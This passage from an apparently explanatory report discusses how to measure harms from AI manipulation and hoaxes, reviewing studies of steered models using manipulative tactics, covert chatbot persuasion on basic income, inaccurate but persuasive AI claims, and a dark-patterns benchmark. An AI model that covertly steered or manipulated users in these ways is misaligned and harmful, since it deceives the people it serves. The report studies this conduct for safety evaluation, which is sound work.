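The nearest item asked participants whether they had enjoyed the conversation. In the policy studies, the steered model scored 4.09 out of 5 and the unsteered model 4.08. This suggests that the manipulation did not make the chat noticeably less pleasant, but someone can enjoy a conversation and worry about it afterwards. Participants also answered the questions before the researchers revealed the deception, so the answers could not show whether anyone felt foolish or betrayed on learning the truth.

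The main obstacle to measuring serious fear is ethical, since researchers may not convince a mother that her daughter has been kidnapped to see how she reacts. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and they used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to study higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

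Using simulated people avoids the ethical problem. Akbulut and colleagues also had the model talk to a second model playing a participant, which let them prompt it more aggressively than they could with real people. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of the steered model's replies in these conversations. Such a simulation can show what a model will write, but not how much it would frighten a real person.

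### How well belief stands in for fear

Measuring belief is a sensible start, because a model that never changes anyone's mind can do little harm through false belief. Measuring belief can also help compare two models on the same hoax, since a version that convinces twice as many people will probably frighten more of them.

Measuring how far a belief moves works much less well for comparing different subjects. Suppose a false message raises a father's estimate of the chance that his child is in danger from 0% to 5%, while a chatbot raises a voter's support for a tax from 30 to 70 out of 100. The voter's belief has moved eight times as far. But if distress depends on the size of the change times the stakes, the father is worse off if his stakes are more than eight times as high, as they would be for nearly any parent.

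The thresholds in Google DeepMind's studies would make this problem worse. A belief counts as flipped only if it crosses the midpoint, so the studies would count the voter but treat the father as unaffected, although he might already be calling the police. They would also miss a dispatcher who thinks a report is probably false but sends a car anyway.

Stronger belief does not always mean more distress. In de Berker and colleagues' shock experiment, uncertainty about a shock was more stressful than certainty. Some false beliefs are also comforting, such as Israelis' confidence in Patriot missiles.

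A participant who comes to favour high-speed rail may have heard a good argument, so a change of belief may not be a change towards something false. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because it includes the effects of honest persuasion. They studied only text conversations in which the model itself did the persuading, and not cases in which a model makes a picture or a voice for a hoaxer to use. Their results are therefore little help in assessing harms like the Santa Ana photograph or a fake kidnapping call.

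### Persuasion in surveys and in everyday use

Research on political persuasion raises the question of whether AI could mislead people on a large scale. That depends on how persuasive a conversation with an AI is and how many people have one.

AI is very persuasive once a conversation has started. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

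The models seemed to win by making more claims. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. A cloned voice on the phone has to speak at roughly human speed, so it might lack this advantage, though it would have a different one if it sounded like the victim's mother.

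Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. These findings are more relevant to false belief than the overall change in opinion, because they suggest that people can't be relied on to notice or discount a model's false claims.

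A separate experiment measured donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence. The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

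Participants in such experiments are paid to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to using it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

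The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted 1% of people and the open conversation shifted 21%. The 1% is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received a covert argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

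These results suggest that it would be difficult to covertly change the views of chatbot users on a large scale. Covertly influencing every user for eight weeks would have about the same average effect as an open conversation with one user in ten. A company could argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made users rate the chatbot as more biased and left them less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though their trust in the platform did not measurably fall.

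The results are much less reassuring about hoaxes. A chatbot can argue about the economy only when a user discusses it, but a hoaxer who phones a police station can be sure that someone will listen. Persuasion fades over months, but that offers little protection against a fake emergency, which needs to be believed for only an hour. On the other hand, people can often check a claim that their mother is in danger by phoning her, and they have no similar way to check an argument for basic income. The experiments therefore can't show whether AI hoaxes would fool more or fewer people than AI arguments do.

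### Harmful texts and scams

Some tests measure distress only as a label on a text. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) contains 401 examples of harmful AI replies, each paired with a safe alternative. Experts put each example into one of seven categories. They put 61 under emotional harm, which the paper defines as content inflicting distress or fear, and another 61 under psychological harm, such as gaslighting and coercion.

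Asif and colleagues asked six language models to judge whether each harmful reply was safe and to name the type of harm. On average, the models correctly judged 82.6% of the examples of emotional harm, with scores from 73.8% to 90.2%. Only physical harm was easier to detect. A model that recognises a frightening message may be useful as a filter, but the score does not measure whether it would write such a message or whether the message would frighten a reader.

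The benchmark also includes a forecast of how long harm will last. Its formula gives half the weight to effects after three months or more, a fifth to the first week, and the rest to the time in between. Experts helped set other weights in the forecast by rating imagined scenarios. Nobody followed real readers for three months, so we can't tell from the forecast how much of the distress from a hoax is brief.

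The simplest tests of scam assistance record whether a model refuses to write a fraudulent message. A high refusal rate is good news, but it gives a fake parcel notice and a fake kidnapping equal weight. A fuller test would show imitation scams to volunteers and record how many replied or agreed to pay, which would measure the money at risk and, roughly, belief. It would still miss the harm to someone who was terrified for ten minutes and then decided not to pay, because it would count that as a failed scam.

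The table compares what the published methods measure.

| Method | Belief | Distress | Money | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | No | Only participants' frustration | No | No |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Fact-checkers' judgement | Not if fleeting | Risk of loss | Risk of disengagement from police and courts |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | No | Small bonuses | General attitudes to AI |
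| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | No | Donations of up to £1 | Only whether the partner seemed to lie |
| Velez and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Trust in the chatbot platform |
| Asif and colleagues | No | Labels on texts | Labels on texts | No |

### What testers could add

The easiest improvement would be to add a few questions about anxiety to existing studies. Researchers could ask them before the conversation, after it, and again after explaining the deception. The last set would measure embarrassment or anger at having been fooled. Google DeepMind's policy studies had about 1,200 people in each condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations.

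Researchers could also cause mild distress, with consent and a full explanation afterwards. Psychologists already do this when they threaten volunteers with unpleasant electric shocks. But people who know that an experiment may deceive them are likely to be more suspicious than someone answering the phone at home, and people prone to panic may decline to take part. Nobody knows how to estimate a mother's terror from a volunteer's unease over losing a £1 bonus.

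Researchers could study serious fear without causing it by following up victims of real hoaxes. They could survey people who believed a hoax, people who heard it but did not believe it, and people in a similar town who never heard it. They would need ethical approval in advance to start within days. Recruiting victims through the police would skew the sample towards the worst affected, as it does in fraud research, so it would be better to use a survey panel that already questions the same people regularly. However, most panels would contain few victims of any one hoax, and some victims would find it painful to go over the event again.

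Testers could then combine the two kinds of evidence. They would first measure how many more people take a false alarm seriously when AI has helped to make it. Participants could know that some of the examples were fake, so nobody would have to believe that they were in danger. The testers would then multiply the difference by the average harm per believer, taken from studies of real victims:

extra harm = *N* × (*p* − *q*) × *c*

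Here *N* is the number of people the hoax reaches, *p* and *q* are the shares who take it seriously with and without AI, and *c* is the average harm to each person who takes it seriously. Suppose a hoax reaches 10,000 people, and AI raises the share who take it seriously from 30% to 40%, or by 1,000 people. If the average harm is £147, as in the invented hoax used earlier to illustrate the QALY method, the extra harm is £147,000.

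The estimate would be rough. People who expect fakes may doubt more than they would at home, which could make both shares too low. The figure for average harm would have to come from a similar hoax, since a fake snake and a fake gunman frighten people very differently. The formula also leaves out later loss of trust and harm to people who never hear the lie, such as victims of swatting.

Testing hoaxes about weapons needs more caution, because a detailed public ranking of the false threats people find most convincing would help anyone planning a hoax. Developers could run these tests privately, with outside reviewers, and publish only the overall scores. Other researchers could not fully check the results, but they could still repeat the method with hoaxes about harmless subjects, such as a snake in a tree.
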